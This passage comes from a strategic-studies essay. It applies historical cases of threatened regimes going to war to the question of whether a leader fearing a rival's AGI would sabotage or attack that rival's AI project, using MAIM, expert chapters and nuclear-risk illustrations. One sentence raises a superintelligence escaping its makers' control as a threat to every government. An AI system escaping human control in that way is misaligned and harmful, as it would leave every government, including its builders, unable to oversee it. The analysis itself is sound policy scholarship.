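The timing is striking because China had earlier refused talks with several of these neighbours, turning down Nepal in 1956, Mongolia in 1957 and 1960, and Pakistan in 1959 and 1961. The Tibetan revolt involved perhaps more than 50,000 rebels, who at their height controlled most of the region outside the main towns and roads. Within months of the fighting in 1959, Premier Zhou Enlai invited Burma and Nepal to negotiate. According to army regulations from May 1960, calming the southwestern frontier required stability both inside and outside it.

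In return for the land it conceded, China got help with repression from its neighbors. Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations on its soil against Tibetan rebels. In the 1990s Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China and closed newspapers. The people harmed were mostly Tibetans and Uighurs.

Fravel's explanation does not cover every case. He identifies three attempts at compromise that did not follow an internal threat: with Burma in 1956, over an island China gave to North Vietnam in 1957, and over river islands it divided with Russia in 2004. China also made no compromises during the chaos of the Cultural Revolution in the late 1960s. He argues that this was because China's leaders had created the chaos deliberately, which is reasonable, but it also sets aside a case that would otherwise count against his explanation.

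A more serious objection is that China may have been seeking allies against the Soviet Union. Fravel replies that China made its first offers to Burma, Nepal and India before Moscow withdrew its experts in July 1960, and that it later negotiated with the Soviet Union too. Hyer (2017), in *China’s Policy of Conciliation and Reduction*, connects the settlements of the early 1960s with a broader policy of easing tension abroad. The two accounts may be compatible, because trouble at home could have caused the broader policy as well. Early in 1962, three foreign policy advisers wrote to Zhou linking easing tensions abroad with recovery from the economic crisis.

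The agreements of the 1990s are weaker evidence than those of the 1960s. The Soviet Union's collapse gave China three new neighbours in Central Asia, all of which needed agreed borders, so a cluster of treaties would have been likely even if Xinjiang had been calm. China also conceded mostly land it could spare. It offered compromises in all sixteen disputes along its land frontier, in only one of four over offshore islands, and in none of the three over Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. Unrest apparently made the Communist Party more willing to give up remote mountains, but not territory on which it had staked its legitimacy.

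China's war with India in October 1962 is the hardest case for the argument. *A Battle for 'Barren Land'*, an essay on the border dispute, notes that the war took place against the background of the Tibetan revolt, and China was also recovering from a famine that had killed at least 20 million people. In April 1960 Zhou offered to accept India's position in the east if India accepted China's in the west. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru refused, and in 1962 India set up posts on disputed land. Fravel treats the attack as an attempt to force India to negotiate after it rejected unconditional talks. Fravel's later *Power Shifts and Escalation* (2007) finds that most of China's uses of force in territorial disputes followed a decline in its bargaining power, a pattern closer to preventive war.

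Insecurity in Tibet therefore seems to have contributed to both the concessions and the war. China's leaders wanted a quiet frontier, so they made concessions to neighbours who were willing to settle. But they believed that India was sheltering rebels and that it wanted Tibet as a buffer state. When a threatened regime thinks a neighbour is supporting a revolt and can't reach a deal with that neighbour, the same insecurity can push the regime towards war, as it may have pushed Saddam Hussein in 1980.

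### When outsiders promise safety

A powerful enemy can try to calm a frightened regime by promising not to overthrow it. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Fidel Castro had survived an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before and expected another. On 26 October he sent Nikita Khrushchev a letter that Khrushchev understood as a request for a nuclear first strike on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Castro expected his country to be destroyed, so he fits the description of a ruler whose punishment can hardly get worse.

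President Kennedy offered assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the missiles under international inspection. Castro refused the inspections, so the pledge never became a formal treaty, and American agents kept plotting against him. But the United States did not invade during the rest of the Cold War, and Castro did not attack it. He took military risks elsewhere, sending tens of thousands of soldiers to Angola from 1975 and later more to Ethiopia. Safety from invasion may have made it easier to spare them.

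It is hard to know how much the pledge itself achieved, because an invasion would have meant heavy losses in any case and Soviet troops remained on the island. The United States probably kept the pledge because breaking it would have meant a new crisis with another great power, the Soviet Union.

Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had no such backer. In December 2003 he agreed to give up his chemical weapons and his nuclear programme, and the United States lifted most sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In March 2011, when he was about to crush a rebellion in Benghazi, the United States, France, Britain and other countries began bombing his forces. Rebels captured and killed him that October. Nobody had promised to protect him from his own people, so Western governments could say that they had broken no agreement, but that made no difference to him.

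In March 2011, months before Gaddafi's death, a spokesman for North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya had been lured into disarming with promises of security so that it could be invaded. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and already wanted to keep them, so the statement may have been a convenient argument for an existing policy. It still describes a real commitment problem, which is worse for a country that has given up its means of retaliation. But Libya's nuclear programme was years away from producing a bomb, so Gaddafi might have fallen even if he had kept it.

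Promises of safe exile have the same weakness. In the earlier example, an insecure ruler needed only an 18 per cent chance of victory to go to war, but an offer of safe retirement raised this to 75 per cent. If he thinks there is only an even chance that his hosts will keep their promise, he needs about 47 per cent, so even an offer he doubts makes him less willing to fight. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, which helped end a civil war. Nigeria handed him over three years later, and he was sentenced to fifty years in prison. His conviction brought justice for his victims, but it probably made later offers of exile harder to believe.

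The United Nations Security Council referred the situation in Libya to the International Criminal Court within two weeks of the first protests. This left Gaddafi fewer places to seek refuge while he still controlled the capital. He had already vowed to die in Libya and might have refused any offer of refuge. But he fought on for months when he had little hope of winning.

### Iran under attack, 2025–26

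Iran's government recently faced threats from both its own people and foreign powers within a few months. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites, and the United States also bombed the nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel. It was much more careful with the United States, giving warning before it struck an American base in Qatar. The fighting ended after twelve days.

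The worst internal threat came that winter, when protests over the falling currency began on 28 December and spread to every part of society. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in International Business Times' *The Iranian Regime Actually Got Close to Falling During January's Uprising* (2026), called them the most serious domestic challenge since the 1979 revolution. The government cut off the internet, put the Revolutionary Guards in charge and let them use heavy machine guns. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran* (2026) dates most of the massacres to 8 and 9 January. The British government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091.

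If fear of revolution commonly drove regimes to attack abroad, Iran would have been likely to do so in January 2026. It had missiles and two enemies its rulers had denounced for decades. But it repressed the protests instead of attacking. The same bulletin mentions reports that Iran halted the executions of more than 800 protesters after the United States threatened to intervene. In February Iranian and American officials held three rounds of indirect talks.

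On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and openly called for regime change. This time Iran held back very little. It hit nine countries within 24 hours, according to CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy*, including five Arab monarchies in the Gulf, and it had drawn in fourteen by 5 March. It struck airports, hotels and energy plants and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries a fifth of the world's oil trade, although its own exports depended on the strait. Chatham House's *Iran and the new Persian Gulf equilibrium* (2026) notes that analysts had long expected Iran to try this in a war that threatened the regime's survival.

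The gambling argument fits this change fairly well. A measured reply in June 2025 left Iran's leaders a good chance of staying in power. By March 2026 their enemies were already trying to kill them, so restraint was much less likely to protect them. But other explanations are possible. CSIS also stresses Iran's wish to deter future attacks, and a secure government might just as easily have concluded that mildness in 2025 had invited a second war. Iran's decision-makers had changed too. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was close to the Revolutionary Guards.

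Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran's earlier restraint as a strategy of keeping its options open while it studied Israeli and American missile defences. It describes the 2026 campaign as a slow effort to make the war more damaging for the enemy, which sounds more like calculation than desperation. That may be right, though a strategy is easier to recognise after it has worked. Iran's leaders took great risks, but they also accepted a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum with the United States in June, before fighting resumed in July.

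The gamble, if it was one, had mixed results. New Lines Magazine's *The Third Gulf War and Its Aftermath* estimates that Iran lost 90 per cent of its navy in five weeks, yet the regime survived and made the United States negotiate. RUSI's *The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War* warned against treating the regime's conduct in the war as proof that it would last, but by early December there had been no second uprising. Chatham House suggests that opponents are reluctant to mobilise while foreigners are bombing their country. They also had reason to fear repression. Arab News' *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (2026) described hard-liners in June as confident they could stop any dissent by force, and Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) reported a new era of repression in October.

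Iran's regime faced massive unrest in January and was attacked in February. War on the Rocks lists the protests among the reasons Iran was unusually weak before the war, and Iran's enemies may have attacked partly because of that weakness. A dataset that recorded only the unrest and the war would seem to support the diversionary theory, even though the threatened regime was the target.

### What the peaceful cases lacked

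Most of the rulers who started wars still had control at home. Argentina's junta, Saddam in 1980 and the ministers in Vienna expected worse trouble later, but their soldiers obeyed them and they faced no imminent uprising. Honecker, the Shah and Assad were much closer to collapse and had no reliable troops to spare. A regime can apparently be in too much danger to go to war, which fits the finding that conflict is most likely when unrest is moderate. The Greek junta was nearly an exception in 1974, but its army was unfit to fight Turkey.

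The rulers who attacked also stood to gain something they needed by defeating their target. Sadat could win back land, Saddam could seize Kuwait's oil and Amin could pursue his mutineers. Gorbachev had no enemy whose defeat would hold the Soviet Union together, and Assad had no hope of beating Israel or Turkey.

Having a neighbour that can make and keep a deal also seems to matter. Iraq had one in 1975, and so did China when it gave up land to governments that could close their borders to rebels. The leaders of Austria-Hungary in 1914 and Iraq in 1980 thought they had no such neighbour, and China reached a similar conclusion about India in 1962.

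Safe exits don't distinguish the leaders who avoided war from those who started one as clearly as the theory suggests. Gorbachev and Assad had safe exits, but so did Galtieri, who invaded the Falklands three months after his predecessor had retired unharmed. Ceaușescu had no safe exit and still didn't start a war, because he had neither the means nor a useful target, and fear of punishment can't lead to a risky war without both.

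Iran had the means to launch missiles in both January and March 2026. The men who were shooting protesters were mostly infantry, militia and police, so the government could have launched missiles without taking them off the streets. It waited until its enemies attacked, which left it little to gain by holding back.

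## How far the record applies to a rival's AGI

Iran's leaders took their greatest risks after their enemies had started trying to kill them. A leader who fears a rival's AGI would have to take a similar risk based on a forecast. The rival would probably also have nuclear weapons, since the United States and China lead in AI. Most writers on the subject imagine an American project and a worried government in Beijing, but the roles could just as well be reversed.

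It is doubtful whether a rival's AGI would put a leader in the same position as most rulers who gambled on war in the past. Those rulers had something vital to lose, an enemy worth defeating and no safer option.

### Whether states will sabotage each other's projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important field. They expect a frightened state to sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and then with military force if necessary, and they expect the threat of sabotage to discourage the rival from racing ahead. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers,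 and that governments should try to make it more stable.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. He then sees about a 60 per cent chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and about a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three premises hold.

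The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. Refusing might only mean rebuilding in safer places, but a war would be most likely to start in this scenario. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and lowering each estimate by 20 points would cut the total to 8 per cent.

Delaney's first premise also covers two different fears. He counts China as having lost its power if the Communist Party falls, or if the party survives but China is no longer a great power. Britain, for example, lost its place among the leading powers after 1945 but kept its system of government. Only the fall of the party would threaten regime survival, so China's leaders must be less likely to expect that than to expect at least one of the two losses.

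Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways that the competition could lead to preventive war. They conclude that such a war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's monopoly. This is compatible with Delaney's estimate, because most sabotage would fall well short of war. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), they think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

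### Whether AGI would end his rule

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI could give any country a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. To escape nuclear retaliation, the country with AGI would need either to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or to stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work correctly the first time, in an operation that nobody can test. The enemy could also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, and find ways of delivering a bomb that missile defences can't stop.

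Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now even a country with an enormous economic lead can't safely invade it. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can bid high. A Chinese leader without AGI would be in a much stronger position than Kim.

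If leaders accept this argument, they lose most of their reason for a desperate attack. But nuclear weapons protect a regime better from invasion than from its own people. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, and they didn't keep the Communist Party in power. A leader might fear that a rival with AGI would turn his citizens or officers against him, and he could hardly threaten nuclear war over a persuasion campaign whose source he couldn't prove. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, and he expects influence campaigns to produce more distrust and division instead. He may be right, but distrust and division can also endanger a government that depends on obedience.

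Even a country that could overthrow a rival government might choose not to. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also keeps the victor's losses small. The United States could lose valuable trade if it removed the Chinese government, and a few surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk. A Chinese leader would be unwise to rely on American restraint, but the possibility gives him some chance of surviving even in the worst case.

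A leader also has much more reason to act if he expects the danger to arrive during his own rule, because once he has left he has no office to lose. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi Jinping faces no term limit and is 73, so he could still be in power a decade from now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but it adds that estimates have fallen quickly and that many people now expect AGI within ten years.

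A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten every government, including the one that built it. Delaney lists this as another reason for China to fear an American project. A leader with that fear would want the project stopped no matter how secure he felt at home, and he would have the same reason to worry about his own country's project.

### Whether he would believe it in time

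Past leaders who attacked to prevent a decline could often predict when it would come. Germany's generals knew that Russia's army programme would be complete by 1917, and Japan's admirals could calculate when their oil would run out. Leaders who fear a rival's AGI have no such date. Delaney points out that a country can expand its computing capacity and AI systems gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack.

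The speed of AI progress affects a rival's decision whether to attack. The rival can probably keep up if AI improves slowly, and may learn of the danger too late if it improves very suddenly. Delaney thinks an advance lasting months or years would be slow enough for China to notice and fast enough to worry it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's best systems were visibly improving themselves at an accelerating rate.

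Spies could tell a leader how good a rival's AI was, but not how it would change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be caught unprepared, when it is too late for an attack to help its leaders.

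A leader can also fear a threat that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI rather than on what it can do. Saddam Hussein probably imagined the American plot he feared in 1990. A ruler could make the same mistake after receiving alarming reports about a foreign AI project that nobody is willing to contradict. Import AI also describes the dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI might become are better prepared for it, but they may also be more willing to attack.

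#### What officials have said

Public statements give little sign that China's leaders expect an American AGI to overthrow them. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI did not belong only to the great powers and should not slide into competition and confrontation. In September, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), the American government said Trump and Xi had agreed at their summit to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded by calling it an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and part of a relationship of "strategic stability". He also said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI.

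A reporter asked Guo whether China was moving towards an American model of AI governance, and he didn't say that it was, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November Mao again called for international cooperation on AI, and EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* reported that Beijing and Washington were in contact about a possible summit.

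American officials have been much more willing than Chinese officials to describe AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to get AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to win such a race.

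None of this is strong evidence about what either leader fears. Trump's slogan may be meant for voters and investors. A terrified Chinese government would have good reason to hide its fear, just as the Austro-Hungarian ministers hid their plans in July 1914. Still, a government that wanted MAIM to work would have to tell its rival that it was prepared to sabotage a dangerous project, and neither government has openly made that threat. Their agreement to talk also suggests that each still sees something to gain from the other's cooperation.

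### Whether an attack could stop the project

An attack on an AI project could range from covert interference to open military force. Delaney argues that advanced AI is relatively easy to disrupt because it depends on a small number of large computing sites. But a country that expected attacks might accept slower progress in order to spread out its computing or protect it better. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American industry already make it hard to cripple without a large attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough.

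Even a successful attack might only delay a rival's AGI. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear programme, which lasted until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War ten years later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again eight months later. Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. Six months could be enough for a country that was nearly level to catch up, but a country several years behind would have to keep attacking an enemy that now expected it.

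The precedents also involve much weaker targets. Iraq, Iran and Syria, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007, had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but Iran was already at war and those countries had no nuclear weapons either. No government has bombed an important technology project on the home territory of a nuclear power to stay ahead or catch up.

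A war over something else might make such an attack easier to consider. Taiwan, which China claims, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, and Delaney notes that attacks on AI projects would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. It would then be very hard to tell whether fear of AGI had caused the war or only affected the choice of targets.

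### What nuclear retaliation does to the gamble

Suppose a ruler values keeping power at 1, overthrow at −2 and nuclear war at −10. He thinks that if he attacks a rival's AGI project and the conflict doesn't become nuclear, he has an 80 per cent chance of keeping power. An attack without escalation is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. If r is the risk of nuclear war, attacking is worth

0.4 × (1 − r) − 10r, which is the same as 0.4 − 10.4r.

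If he has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the rival's AGI, waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, and he would not attack even if he were certain that the conflict would stay conventional. If his chance of surviving is only 50 per cent, waiting is worth −0.5, and he attacks if the risk of nuclear war is below about 9 per cent. If his chance of surviving is 20 per cent, he attacks if the risk of nuclear war is below about 17 per cent.

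Rulers in the earlier examples accepted very poor odds because defeat would be little worse for them than the overthrow they already feared. Nuclear war would be much worse than overthrow, so even a ruler who is certain to be overthrown if he waits should refuse to attack when the risk of nuclear war is above about 23 per cent.

This depends on the ruler caring about more than his own fate. If he doesn't care what happens to his family, his party and his country, dying in a nuclear war may be no worse for him than being executed. The last column of the table shows how much more risk he would take in that case.

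| Ruler's chance of surviving the rival's AGI | Highest risk of nuclear war an autocrat accepts | An elected president who can retire safely | An autocrat who values nuclear war at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never attacks | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 50% | about 9% | about 3% | about 38% |
| 20% | about 17% | about 6% | 75% |

Fidel Castro's letter of October 1962 suggests that the last kind of reasoning is possible, although he expected Cuba to be destroyed along with him. Such reasoning is probably rare, because most rulers have children, colleagues and some attachment to their country, and those who can order a nuclear war usually have advisers who want to survive.

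The elected president in the table values losing office at 0 instead of −2, so he has less to gain from an attack and accepts about a third as much risk. This fits the finding that leaders who fear only regular removal start fewer crises. But a president might also expect a rival's AGI to endanger his whole country, and leaving office safely would not protect him from that. He would then be weighing the danger to the state, and the difference between him and the autocrat would mostly disappear.

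The assumed 80 per cent chance that the attacker keeps power is also optimistic. If a successful attack gave him a 95 per cent chance and a failed one left him at 50 per cent, he would need a two-in-three chance of stopping the project to reach 80 per cent overall. If that chance were only one in three, the nuclear risk he would accept would fall from about 9 to about 5 per cent.

Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war to within a few percentage points, and leaders have sometimes accepted risks far above those in the table. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, though the crisis did not threaten his own rule. Rendall and colleagues argue from the crisis that a government might again risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Kennedy made his estimate afterwards, and he had chosen a blockade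 over the air strike that some advisers wanted, so it isn't clear that he knowingly took a risk that large. But the crisis is still a reason not to assume that leaders will be as cautious as the illustration suggests.

Smaller attacks are harder to rule out. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage a major attack on either country's AI industry, but that a small enough attack would carry little danger of nuclear retaliation. If the attacker could also hide its responsibility, it might face little danger of any retaliation. But the attacks that are easiest to hide are likely to do less damage, so a leader who is sure that AGI will end his rule may find them insufficient. He might start with one and then feel obliged to go further.

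### Catching up, theft and agreement

A ruler facing a foreign AI project probably has years to try to catch up, while one facing a mutiny may have only days and few choices. Mueller suggests that China might be happy to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, attacking the project would be self-defeating and spying on it would be a priority. Delaney agrees that China may rely on following closely behind, but warns that its shortage of computing power could keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

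Stalin chose this course after 1945. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, had just used it twice and was openly hostile to communism. Stalin had agents inside the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet bomb programme everything it asked for, and tested a weapon in August 1949. He had no realistic means of attacking the American programme, so his patience is weak evidence of what he would have preferred. But he also avoided a war in Europe, where his army was strong, while the American monopoly was supposedly most dangerous to him. A state facing a rival's AGI may have less time than Stalin did, because the rival could use its AGI to improve its AI further.

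Fearon gives another reason to expect a slower change. Even brilliant weapon designs need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions before an army can use them. A leader who has fallen behind in research may still have time to respond before many of the new weapons exist.

An agreement would be safer than either a race or an attack, but it would run into the commitment problem. If the advantage from AGI is large and sudden, each side will be tempted to cheat in secret, and Powell's argument implies that promises about the future won't then be enough. China's border settlements of the 1960s worked partly because China could see whether a neighbour was still sheltering rebels. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, explain that AI is harder to check because civilian and military systems can be almost identical, and inspections thorough enough to tell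 them apart might expose commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military AI easier to recognise. Such standards would help with weapons, but they wouldn't show what a very capable civilian system could do.

Shared dangers might make an agreement more attractive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race with game theory and finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Delaney argues that a China frightened enough to attack American AI would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. That is plausible if its leaders fear the technology itself, but if they fear only American power, they might prefer limits on the United States alone.

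A country can also try to reduce the damage a rival's AGI could do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States do this by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's new military capabilities. China could do much the same, for example by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. On Fearon's account, this should be enough to deter an invasion. It would be less help to a ruler who expects the rival to use his own citizens against him.

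### The country that gets there first

Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies points to a danger that has little to do with threatened leaders. A government that already has AGI knows the technology works. It may also have better means of attacking and less to fear from retaliation, while its rival is still catching up. A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding for preventive attacks generally.

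The leader of such a country would be in a strong position, so gambling for resurrection would not explain his attack. He might attack to protect his country against a dangerous rival or simply to keep an advantage, and in either case he could be secure at home. The studies of coups and revolutions provide no evidence about how likely he would be to attack.

Nuclear history is a better guide, though some states attacked a rival's nuclear programme and others held back. Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. President Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college for openly discussing it. Kennedy's government considered action against China's nuclear programme in 1963, but the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb the next year. Israel, however, destroyed the Iraqi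 and Syrian reactors to keep those countries from getting nuclear weapons. It risked much less than the United States would have. If AGI made an attack on a rival seem low-risk, Truman's restraint would be less reassuring.

If a Chinese leader thought the Americans would attack Chinese AI as soon as they had AGI, he would have more reason to act early, even if they had no wish to overthrow him. The same holds for an American president who thought China was about to reach AGI first.

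### Making an attack less tempting

#### Assurances

The country ahead could promise not to use AGI to overthrow foreign governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable. One difficulty is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may do little to deter it once AGI has made it far richer and stronger. Another is that the country's intentions could change, because new leaders take office and great power may alter what existing leaders want.

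A country can't prove its good intentions by spending money, because an aggressive country would pay even more than a peaceful one. Both would pay to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one also expects to dominate its rivals later. Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a country would lose if it broke its word, although the deposit might have to be enormous. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave, but a foreign government would have trouble checking that nobody had changed the system or that the United States had no other system hidden away.

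The record of earlier promises is similarly discouraging. Castro had the Soviet Union to hold the United States to its pledge not to invade Cuba, but Gaddafi had no such protector. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would have no equal that could punish it for breaking its word.

An assurance can prevent an attack even if a rival only partly believes it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AGI will bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Suppose a leader thinks each of these three outcomes is 70 per cent likely and treats them as independent. His danger of overthrow is then about 34 per cent, and in the illustration he would accept about a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war to stop the project. If American assurances lowered his estimate that the United States would destroy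 other governments from 70 to 40 per cent, his danger would fall just below 20 per cent and he wouldn't attack.

Even a modest change in the leader's beliefs might therefore help, and some ways of achieving it require little sacrifice. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, though he admits that companies looking for investment have a strong reason to exaggerate it. Regular talks could also correct false alarms. Patell and Guest think talks alone are weak evidence of good intentions, because a government gives up nothing by making a private promise, but talks can still show whether a rival is becoming more afraid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats.

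#### Safe exits

An offer of safe exile could in principle do even more. If the ruler could retire safely after losing power to a rival's AGI, but only if he hadn't attacked, a 50 per cent chance of survival would be enough to keep him from attacking. With a 20 per cent chance, he would accept only about a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war.

It is hard to see who could make this offer. The rival would have AGI, so no other host could protect the ruler if the rival changed its mind. Charles Taylor's hosts handed him over after three years, though they faced nothing like that imbalance of power. Exile also saves only a few people, while a threat to the regime's survival endangers everyone who depends on the ruling group. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members. Colleagues with much to lose and no refuge abroad might remove any leader they suspected of arranging his own escape.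 In August 1991 Gorbachev's colleagues detained him because they feared what his reforms would do to the Soviet state.

Assuring the whole ruling group that it could keep its power at home would be more useful than offering exile, but this would be a promise of restraint, and such promises are hard to make believable.

#### Threats of retaliation

A threat to retaliate works by making an attack more dangerous. If the threat raised the risk of nuclear war after an attack from 5 to 15 per cent, it would deter the ruler with a 50 per cent chance of surviving AGI but not the one with a 20 per cent chance, so the most frightened leaders are the hardest to deter this way. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because the alternative seemed intolerable.

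Conventional retaliation can also affect the decision. If a ruler with a 50 per cent chance of surviving AGI expected a conventional response to reduce his chance of keeping power from 80 to 60 per cent, the nuclear risk he would accept would drop from about 9 to about 3 per cent. A conventional threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one because carrying it out is less dangerous for the country that makes it, but that country still has to find out who attacked.

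Threats can also undermine assurances. A country that prepares to punish any attack may look as if it is preparing to attack, and Mueller points out that it can't protect its AI projects as fully as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rivals. MAIM requires some exposure, since a state can deter a rival's project only if it can damage that project. Better ways of identifying attackers and repairing damage avoid most of this problem, because they discourage small attacks without giving a frightened rival much new to fear.
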